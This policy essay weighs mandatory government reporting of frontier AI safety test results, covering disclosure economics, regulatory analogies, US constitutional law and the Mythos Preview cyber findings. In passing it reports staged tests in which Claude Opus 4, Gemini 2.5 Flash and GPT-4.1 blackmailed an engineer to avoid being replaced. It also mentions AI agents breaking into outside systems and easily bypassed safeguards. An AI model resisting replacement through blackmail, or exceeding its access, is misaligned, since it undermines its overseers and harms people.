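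Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He considered openness about code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately, and thought that most openness was beneficial in the short term. He worried about the later period when developers are close to building very advanced AI. A company with a twelve-month lead can spend six months on extra safety work and still finish first, but if it publishes its methods and its lead shrinks to two months, the same safety work would put it behind a rival.

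Openness about safety techniques and goals doesn't have this drawback, and Bostrom thought both kinds of openness were probably good in the long run as well. He was less sure about sharing capabilities, because news of a breakthrough might make competitors hurry. That is a possible reason not to publish a striking test result, but it gives a company little reason to keep the result from a government that won't pass it on to competitors.

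### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Computer security has a long tradition of disclosing flaws. A researcher who finds a bug usually tells the software's maker, waits for a fix and then publishes. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether the same practice suits AI research and concluded that the answer depends on who can make better use of the information.

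Publication helps attackers more if they would not have found the information anyway and have the skill to use it. Its value to defenders depends mainly on whether it leads more people to work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how easily that solution can reach everyone who needs it. A company can repair a software bug once and send the repair to millions of computers in days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warned AI researchers against assuming that disclosure favours defence just because it often does for software.

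Their argument doesn't favour secrecy in general. If the developer can repair a weakness in a safeguard next week, there is a good case for delaying publication. If the weakness is in an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, the developer can't make them install a repaired version, and publishing the details may do more harm.

### Open-weight models and marginal risk

A company is most open when it releases a model's weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that critics should measure the marginal risk of a release, meaning how much more harm people could do with the open model than with what they already have, such as search engines, textbooks and closed models. If a library book already explains how to culture a bacterium, a model that explains it adds little risk. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed studies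 of several kinds of misuse and found that most had not made the full comparison.

OpenAI tried to make such a comparison in August 2025 before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, and in biology it did only slightly better than open models that anyone could already download. This helped OpenAI decide to release gpt-oss.

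One objection is that if each release can be slightly more dangerous than the last, twenty acceptable releases may add up to a risk nobody would have accepted in one step. The baseline has also moved a long way since 2024. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had the greatest cyber ability of any open-weight model so far, and Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, concluded that the model's safeguards were easy to bypass, as CNN Chile reported. Anyone who has downloaded GLM-5.3 can keep using it, whatever regulators later decide.

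Supporters of open models have an answer to part of this. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts about biological threats from the training data so that the model never learned the material. The model still lacked this knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of such text. It could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, so the method would offer less protection against a user who already has the right documents. Publishing the method also makes other developers' models safer, which is a reason not to keep all such methods secret.

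### Which security reasons apply to test results

The danger of stolen weights gives companies little reason to keep test results secret. Knowing how many steps of a simulated attack Claude Mythos Preview completed doesn't help anyone steal its weights, and few results reveal how a company trained its model.

Publishing a model's raw test logs, unlike its scores, could help other developers distill it. Mythos Preview's test involved ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, so its logs could contain as many as a billion tokens. Much of that would be repetition, but the rest would show a frontier model working through a hard task, possibly including its chain of thought. By comparison, the American agencies say Chinese developers collected billions of tokens of text. A company would be right to object to publishing such logs.

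Results from safeguard tests can also be dangerous because attackers could copy the successful attempts if they had a record of them. A report that gives only the success rate, such as 3% of attempts to get past a filter, still gives the public useful information about the filter.

Biological test results are the hardest to publish in detail, because defences against biological threats are so slow. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) measures the ability to solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The researchers published the scores but did not release the questions to the public. A model's correct answers could help someone who is stuck on a laboratory problem, and future models could train on public questions, which would make the test worthless.

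Biologists have faced this problem before. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to publish the conclusions of two studies in which scientists had made bird flu spread between ferrets, but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Officials couldn't find a workable way to give those details only to researchers who needed them, and in March 2012 the board supported publishing revised versions of both papers.

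A government is an obvious candidate to receive test details that the public shouldn't see. From the log of a successful biological test, its experts could judge whether the model had given a workable procedure or only a plausible one, which they couldn't tell from a published score. The reasons for not publishing the log don't apply to a confidential copy, as long as the government keeps it secure.

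## The case for requiring companies to share test results

Supporters of a legal duty need to explain why companies shouldn't decide for themselves whether to share test results. Showing that a government may be able to keep a dangerous test log confidential isn't enough.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required AI companies to share safety test results with the US government, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (Geo News, 2026). Discussion of mandatory rules resumed after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes "a remarkable shift" in the debate since then, most noticeably among Trump's own officials.

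### Early warning

A developer tests its new model first, so it learns of dangers before the people they would harm. If a model can break into hospital computers, hospitals need to know in time to fix their software. Supporters of required sharing want the government to get that warning even if the company doesn't want to give it.

Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, after spending 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage the company's systems. Over the next few weeks, the model found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another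 flaw was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it.

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It instead gave access to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. Many had already been using the model for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also let government bodies test it and was briefing the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American power plants, banks and other civilian targets. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported that the Treasury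 Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of Wall Street banks the same day to warn them about the model.

Other defenders had to wait longer. Two weeks after the announcement, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, could use the model but CISA still couldn't, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CISA got full access in June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). In Europe, the president of Germany's central bank said in April that all relevant institutions should have access, not just big American companies (Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026)). European banks still had no access in May, when Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that watches for threats to the financial system,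 according to Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026).

The head start mattered because it would be short. In April, the head of Anthropic's testing team expected other companies to release similar models within 6 to 18 months. By June, Anthropic's estimate was 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Some defenders used the time well. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. But the maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, couldn't keep up. By then they had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked the company to slow down. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws of all kinds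 to open-source projects and knew of repairs to 629, or 12%, according to Anthropic (2026). Some of the remaining reports were recent and some may be false alarms. But Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw found by the model took two weeks to repair on average, and the maintainers had hundreds to repair, so a few extra weeks of warning help a lot.

Even opponents of a mandate accept that this gap exists. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) describe a "widening asymmetry" in which developers understand what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that have to defend against misuse. They doubt that the president has the legal power to order tests, and they propose that companies voluntarily give CAISI, the US testing office, two or three weeks with a model before release. If CAISI found a serious threat, CISA could pay for help for those who needed to prepare.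 Ball and Frazier admit that companies might not agree, but think they have good reasons to do so, since none would want to be known as the one that skipped the test before a wave of cyberattacks.

Opponents of a legal duty could point to Mythos. Anthropic briefed the government, limited the release and published its findings, though no law required it to. A Bloomberg editorial, *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), praised this as a "public-spirited process". Supporters of a duty answer that the public was lucky that Anthropic was the developer. A footnote in the model's system card makes clear that Anthropic's safety policy didn't require it to hold the model back, so another company with the same results and a similar policy could have put the model on sale. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes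 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, as saying that "the government has to know about this stuff", and if he is right, that includes results a developer would rather not share.

A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. By April CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported that Trump's officials treated the subject as a "hot potato" because the administration was in a political fight with Anthropic. When CISA got the model, the White House had not set clear rules for how to use it. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic's Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026) reported that CISA was checking government code with the model by July. A reporting law would not have removed any of these obstacles. Mythos is therefore good evidence that early warning is valuable, but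 weaker evidence that the lack of a law was the obstacle.

### Competition between developers

Supporters also argue that a company that tests carefully or admits to problems loses business to one that doesn't. Suppose two companies with equally good models are each deciding whether to spend an extra month and $50 million on testing (all figures here are invented). If only one does the extra testing, it also loses $300 million in sales to the other. An accident with either model would damage the whole industry. The expected cost of an accident to each company is $200 million if neither does the extra testing, $100 million if one does, and nothing if both do. The table shows what a company gains or loses, in millions of dollars.

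| | Rival tests | Rival doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | −50 | −450 |
| **Company doesn't test** | +200 | −200 |

Each company does better by skipping the extra month of testing, whatever its rival does. So both skip it and lose $200 million each, although they would have lost only $50 million each if both had tested. A law that binds both companies can fix this problem, which neither can fix by being conscientious on its own.

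OpenAI has acknowledged this pressure in its own safety policy. In the version published in April 2025, the company said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

A company that publishes its safety test results can appear to have a problem that its competitors don't, even when they share it. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer in a staged test to avoid being replaced. News coverage around the world focused on Claude, and readers could easily have concluded that only Anthropic's model had this problem. The next month, Anthropic ran a similar test on other companies' models, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also resorted to blackmail in most attempts.

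But candour about danger can also be good publicity. Ball and Frazier mention that some people dismissed the decision to withhold Mythos as a public relations move, and a company that says its model is too good at hacking to sell is also advertising the model's ability. Business customers may also prefer a supplier that tests thoroughly. The size of the penalty for candour is therefore uncertain and probably depends on the type of result. A company may be much more willing to publicise what its model can do than to report that its safeguards failed.

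Requiring companies to report results would not by itself change the figures in the table, since a company could comply by running a few quick tests and promptly reporting the results. To remove the advantage of testing less, the law has to specify which tests a company must run. It also has to apply to the competitors that matter. A US law would not bind a Chinese developer that releases its model only in China or publishes the weights online, and OpenAI has said that compatible international standards will be necessary.

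### Why silence doesn't give companies away

An economist might doubt that a law is needed, because a company with good test results will publish them and customers can take silence as a sign of bad ones. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that, under certain conditions, this reasoning leads nearly all sellers to disclose.

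Suppose three companies have each tested their own model and know the chance that it will cause a customer serious harm within a year. The chances are 1%, 4% and 10%. Customers know these three figures but not which figure belongs to which company, and they pay less for a model they think is riskier.

1. If all three companies stay silent, customers put each one's risk at the average, 5%. The company at 1% can do better by publishing its result, so it does.
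2. Customers now know that the two silent companies are at 4% and 10%, so they put each one's risk at 7%. The company at 4% can do better by publishing, so it does too.
3. Only the company at 10% is still silent, and customers know exactly what its silence means. It gains nothing by hiding the result.

Economists call this "unravelling". It needs no regulator, and with a hundred companies the same steps would run down the whole list.

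This argument only works if customers can trust what a company publishes. Grossman and Milgrom assumed that a seller may keep quiet but can't lie, for instance because a buyer could check the claim later. If nobody can check a test result, the company at 10% can publish "1%" like everyone else. Customers then learn nothing from the published figures and go back to assuming 5% for all three. Companies can usually get the same effect without lying, by choosing an easy test or stopping before the model has shown its full ability, and then reporting the score accurately.

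Anthropic's Mythos model shows how hard it can be to check a company's claims. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the company had withheld the details of its findings and in effect said "trust us". Anthropic had a respectable reason, because more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired when it announced them, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. The UK AI Security Institute could check the model's hacking ability itself because Anthropic gave it access, but an ordinary customer could check neither that ability nor the findings.

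Unravelling also fails when outsiders can't tell whether a company has run a test at all. Ronald Dye made this point in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose there are now six companies, two at each level of risk, and only one of each pair has tested its model. The tested companies at 1% and 4% publish. The tested company at 10% keeps quiet, alongside three untested companies whose risks are 1%, 4% and 10%. Customers can't tell these four apart, so they put the risk of each at the average:

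(1% + 4% + 10% + 10%) ÷ 4 = 6.25%

A company that knows its model is dangerous but says nothing now appears much safer than it is, because outsiders cannot tell whether it knows about the danger. If it had to tell a government which tests it had run and share all the results, it could no longer hide what it knows.

The customers in these examples also suffer the harm themselves, so they have a reason to care about it. A bank choosing a model to write software does not expect the model to help someone make a biological weapon, and if the model did, the victims would mostly be other people. The bank might ignore the AI company's silence about biological tests, even if it understood what the silence meant.

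Consumers can fail to infer bad news from missing information, even in a much simpler market than AI. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000), Alan Mathios studied sales of salad dressing before and after US law made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the law, low-fat dressings carried labels voluntarily, and most of the fattier ones did not. The dressings highest in fat lost market share once they had to carry labels, which suggests that some shoppers had not taken a missing label as a sign of high fat, as the theory supposes they would.

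A badly designed disclosure requirement could discourage companies from testing their models. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed that a seller may choose to test its product if it can hide bad results, but may prefer not to if it must publish whatever it finds. A law that made companies report any sign that a model was deceiving its developers, but didn't make them look for such signs, would give them a reason to stop looking. This is another argument for specifying in the law which tests companies must run.

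Companies sometimes publish unfavorable findings voluntarily. The Mythos Preview system card says that the risk from the model acting against its developers' wishes was very low but higher than for earlier models. It also says that Anthropic had discovered mistakes late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do. These admissions are useful but hard to interpret without comparable reports from competitors, because a developer that admits to no mistakes may have made fewer or may have disclosed less.

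### Medicines, aircraft and banks

Supporters often point out that other industries already have to show safety results to a government. The table gives the American arrangements.

| | What companies report | Who receives it | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Results of clinical trials, data on individual patients, and how the drug is made | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Summaries of many trials, and the FDA's reviews of drugs it approves, with trade secrets removed |
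| Aircraft | Evidence that a design meets safety standards, including flight tests, and later failures and defects | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The standards and the certificate, but little of the design data |
| Large banks | Detailed data on loans, investments and trading | Federal Reserve | Each bank's projected losses and capital in an imagined recession, but not the data behind them |

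The medical comparison is the best evidence that governments can learn things from full results that they couldn't learn from published ones. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), by Turner, Matthews and colleagues, compared the results drug companies gave the FDA with those in medical journals. The FDA had results from 74 trials and considered 38 of them positive. Journals published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made the outcome look positive, and only three were published as the FDA saw them. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA's figure was 51%.

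A drug has a fixed formula and a stated purpose, and a trial measures directly whether patients get better. A frontier model has thousands of uses, and its testers can't measure how many people it will help to commit crimes, so they use substitutes such as tests on a simulated network. A government would therefore learn less about a model from a complete set of results than the FDA learns about a pill. Drug trials also take years, longer than most models stay on the market.

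Regulators and manufacturers have based many aviation safety standards on a century of crashes, whose causes investigators can usually find. AI developers have to look for dangers that haven't yet caused a disaster, so there is much less agreement about what they should test. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a duty to report is not enough if the company controls what the regulator sees. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The FAA had a legal right to information about MCAS but didn't get it in time. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software.

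Bank stress tests are closest to what many supporters want for AI, because they separate what the government sees from what the public sees. Banks give the Federal Reserve commercially sensitive data, the Fed runs its own calculations, and the public gets a result for each bank without learning who its borrowers are. In the first round in 2009, the Fed tested 19 large banking companies and announced that ten needed to raise a total of about $75 billion.

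Bank stress tests can still miss the real danger. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European stress test comfortably in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October. AI also has no equivalent of the usual remedy for a bank that does badly, which is to hold more capital against its losses, in an amount that can be calculated precisely. A company whose model does badly in a test of biological knowledge has to improve its safeguards, restrict access or retrain the model, and nobody can calculate how much of this is enough.

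All three American regulators can act on the reports they receive. The FDA and the FAA can keep a product off the market, and the Federal Reserve can make a weak bank hold more capital, which limits what it pays its shareholders. The comparison therefore only partly supports a rule that would require AI companies to submit their results but leave them free to release whatever they like.

### Who wants reports and who wants approval

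Noam Kolt, Markus Anderljung and colleagues argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) that developers should share safety-critical information with government, other developers and independent experts, through both voluntary arrangements and regulation. Governments could use this information to write better-targeted rules, and developers could check their own models for dangers reported by competitors. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, defends a similar approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can check their claims. This approach is attractive because nobody yet knows what the right safety rules are, and reports would help to identify them.

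Others think the government should also be able to block models. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, welcomed the order as a step in the right direction but said that voluntary frameworks were not enough and that the government needed the power to block models that posed an unacceptable risk to national security.

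Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, also wants mandatory government reviews before release and introduced a bill for them in November. He said private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk.

OpenAI's position has moved furthest. It had previously resisted regulation, as NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* noted. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework and a stronger CAISI. The federal evaluator in that plan could test a model but not stop its release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. On 9 September, after several incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane,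 went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), calling for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do.

OpenAI asked Congress for testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting, and wanted it to act before adjourning in December, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The company said the recent jump in capabilities had led it to reconsider some state bills it hadn't previously endorsed. OpenAI may be asking for more than reporting. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* describes the list as including "pre-deployment evaluation gates", and a model would ordinarily have to pass a gate before release. It matters who would decide whether the model had passed, since a company can set its own gate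 without giving the government any say.

Critics close to the White House say that companies like OpenAI want rules that will protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome, but it proposed applying the rules only to the handful of companies building the most powerful models, which would spare most small firms. It also said the rules should not be used to restrict open models. If open models were exempt from reporting, a government could still download the weights and run its own tests, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. But it could do so only after the weights were released to everyone, too late for an early warning.

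## The case against a requirement

In late May 2026, three months before OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules, opponents of regulation nearly stopped an executive order on testing frontier models that required nothing of AI companies. The White House invited AI executives to watch President Trump sign the order, then abruptly cancelled the event. The cancellation followed an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". He had warned Trump that it would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China, according to Geo News.

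A draft of the order that Trump signed in June would have let developers give the government up to 90 days with a model before releasing it to other partners. Companies wanted 14 days, and the final order set the period at 30. Both versions made the sharing voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, still called the order's voluntarism a "continuing fiction". He warned that open-ended orders like this one can give officials more ways to control AI, possibly including its output.

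A compulsory scheme would face all these objections and several legal ones.

### The president's authority

President Biden based his 2023 reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to help the government get what it needed from private industry. Ball and Frazier find no part of the act that comfortably supports compulsory vetting of AI models. Title I lets the president make companies accept and prioritise defence contracts. Title III lets him encourage production of critical goods with loan guarantees and grants. Title VII comes closest, because it lets officials collect information from companies and inspect their records and premises, but Ball and Frazier say the usual purpose of this power is to find weak points in supply chains the country would need in a war. They also doubt that courts would accept the president's emergency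 economic powers or the Communications Act of 1934 as a basis for such vetting.

Biden's lawyers could have replied that Title VII is about collecting information and that a test report is information. That argument is stronger for a report than for a demand to hand over the model itself. No court ruled on it. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but hadn't finished them when Trump revoked the order.

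Congress could remove this difficulty by passing a statute. Ball and Frazier's argument is therefore about what a president can do alone, and it gives Congress no reason to hold back. Until Congress acts, the argument still matters in practice, because a president who relied on the 1950 act would risk losing in court, and the next president could cancel the rule in a day.

### Compelled speech

A statute would still have to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts apply it to companies too, and how strictly they review a disclosure law depends largely on what the law requires the company to say.

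The Supreme Court set the most lenient standard in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission, saying that a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a business's services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply this standard to a California law that made licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, post a notice about the state's free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused because the notice wasn't about the clinics' own services and because abortion is a controversial subject.

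Opponents of AI reporting can also cite two 2024 decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report how they defined hate speech, disinformation and similar categories. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned another that required online businesses to report on the harm their services might do to children. The court applied strict scrutiny to both, a test few laws pass because the state must show that the law serves a compelling purpose and burdens speech no more than necessary. *NetChoice* is harder for supporters of AI reporting to answer, because California argued that the First Amendment didn't apply to a confidential report to the government, and the court disagreed. A developer could argue that a report on whether its model might help terrorists is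 similarly an opinion about a disputed danger.

The best reply is in the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon requires drug companies to report large price rises to a state agency and explain them, and the industry's association, PhRMA, sued. The court ruled for Oregon on the speech claim by two votes to one. Judge Lucy Koh wrote that the 2024 cases had depended on companies being made to give subjective opinions on political questions, whereas Oregon was asking drug companies about their own products. She added that such duties are ordinary, since charities report their finances to the tax authorities and makers of medical devices report injuries to the FDA.

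Her opinion also explains why a court might treat a required report to an agency more leniently than a required public statement. A report doesn't make a company deliver the government's message to its own customers, as a warning in its advertisements would, and the government can publish the information itself. The Supreme Court made a similar point in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). It struck down a rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they raised had reached charities, but said that the state could collect and publish the same figures. Two other federal appeals courts have treated reports to the tax authority and the financial regulator leniently for related reasons.

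The Ninth Circuit found the case for reviewing reports to agencies more leniently compelling but didn't formally adopt that approach, because Oregon's law survived anyway under intermediate scrutiny, the test the court used for commercial speech. That test requires a law to directly advance a substantial public interest without going much further than it needs to. Developers could argue that their reports differ from Oregon's, which covered the prices of drugs already on sale. A model in testing isn't on sale yet, and a confidential log of a simulated attack doesn't help any customer choose a product. A court might therefore decide that the log isn't commercial speech and apply strict scrutiny. The government could still argue that preventing a biological attack is a compelling purpose and that a confidential report burdens speech about as little as a reporting law can.

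A November 2026 ruling on climate disclosure gives a better idea of what governments may be able to make companies disclose. The Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). But it found that the state probably couldn't make companies publish reports on their climate-related financial risks, because those reports require predictions and subjective judgements.

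Reporting that a model "completed 22 of the 32 steps" is much like reporting an emissions figure, while stating that it "poses a low risk of catastrophe" is much like publishing a climate risk report. A law that required developers to share results, methods and logs would therefore be easier to defend than one that required them to say how dangerous they think their models are, and it would give the government more information.

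All of this could change if the Supreme Court hears PhRMA's appeal. Moreno (2026) reported in *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* that in June the Court asked the federal government whether it should.

### xAI's lawsuit over training data

The main test of these arguments in AI so far is about design, not safety. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover at least twelve topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is and how the company cleaned it. xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that gives competitors a roadmap, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The company says the law takes its property without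 compensation, compels it to speak and is too vague to follow.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, for reasons described in PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had talked about AI companies in general and hadn't shown that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. On speech, he thought the law probably regulated commercial speech, because it helps customers compare products. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point, which wasn't enough. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without suing, which probably didn't help xAI's case.

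xAI appealed. At a hearing on 18 November the Ninth Circuit's judges appeared sceptical of its case and brought up the drug-price and climate rulings, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. California has support from an organisation that exists to defend free speech. The Knight Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* argues that governments should have plenty of room to require accurate information about commercial products.

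AB 2013 makes companies publish facts about how they built their models, so it is harder to defend than a duty to report safety test results to the government in confidence would be. If California wins, such a reporting duty probably becomes easier to defend too. A court could still uphold the duty even if xAI wins, particularly against the claim that it takes property.

### Trade secrets as property

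The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its health and safety data. Federal law let the agency publish some of the data and use them when considering competitors' applications.

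The Court's answer depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so disclosing secrets from those years, or using them for a competitor, could be a taking. Congress then changed the law. Monsanto knew the new terms and kept submitting data so it could sell pesticides, so it had no claim over anything it submitted later. Even for the earlier data it could only seek compensation, and the Court didn't stop the programme.

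A legislature could follow the Monsanto ruling by stating from the start which results the government may publish and which it must keep secret. Opponents can answer that Monsanto received permission in return to sell a dangerous product in a long-regulated industry. AI companies have never needed permission to sell software. PhRMA's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2026) accuses the Ninth Circuit of inventing an exception to property rights for highly regulated industries, and AI developers could say that they aren't in one. They could also cite *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies submit each brand's ingredients and allowed the state to publish them.

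The property argument is much stronger against publishing test results than against reporting them to a government in confidence, because confidential reporting doesn't make a secret public. In Oregon, drug companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by the end of 2023, by PhRMA's count, and the state had published none of them. To use the argument against reporting, a developer would also have to explain which secret a test score reveals.

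### Whether a duty to report discourages testing

Matthews and Postlewaite worried that a duty to publish bad results discourages testing, a concern that would apply even if every court approved the law. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, weighed this concern against the benefit to customers, who are better off if a company has to reveal whatever it already knows.

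Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety test costs $5 million. It has an 80% chance of a good result, which would add $10 million in sales if the company published it, and a 20% chance of a bad result, which would lose the company $40 million in sales if customers heard about it. Customers can't tell whether a silent company has run the test, so assume that a company loses no sales by staying silent.

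| | Good result (80%) | Bad result (20%) | Average gain after paying for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company may keep quiet** | +$10 million | 0 | +$3 million |
| **Company must publish** | +$10 million | −$40 million | −$5 million |

A requirement to publish safety test results can discourage companies from testing. Suppose a test costs a company $5 million and its model has a four in five chance of doing well. If the company may keep a bad result private, it runs the test and tells customers if the model does well. If it must publish either way, the possible gain and loss cancel out on average, leaving it $5 million worse off. So it doesn't test, it has nothing to publish, and even its own engineers don't know whether the model is dangerous.

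Polinsky and Shavell conclude that this effect could, but does not always, make voluntary disclosure better for society. Shavell had earlier favoured mandatory disclosure by sellers in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994). In that paper's model, sellers who are free to stay silent spend too much on gathering information, because some of it helps them sell the product without improving it. That concern applies less to tests for dangerous abilities, because a developer that finds one can add safeguards.

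The usual reply is that the law can require companies to run the test as well as share the results. A company then pays the $5 million either way, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant. It could still run a weak test, so the law would also have to set standards for testing methods.

The example also changes if the report goes to the government in confidence. Customers never hear of a bad result, so the company loses no sales, and the test is worth $3 million on average, as it was without any duty. Polinsky and Shavell's argument is therefore good against compulsory publication but weak against confidential reporting. It is strong again if the government can delay a release after a bad result, because a delay also reduces sales.

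### The cost of waiting

Sacks's complaint was mainly about speed. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. When competitors are that close together, a company that has to wait 30 days may be overtaken by a rival before its model goes on sale.

How much a delay costs a company depends on who else has to wait. If all three companies had faced the same 30 days, they would have released their models in the same order, and customers would have waited a month longer for better models. A developer not covered by the law wouldn't have had to wait. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at four months in early 2026. Thirty days is a quarter of that lag, and the 90 days in the first draft of Trump's order would have been three quarters. Under the earlier hypothetical figures for the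 value of a lead, each month of waiting could cost Anthropic over $500 million.

A company can keep using its own model while it waits to release it. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it. Delaying a release holds up sales much more than research, so the argument against delay is weaker when it concerns the race with China than when it concerns companies' income, although that income pays for the research.

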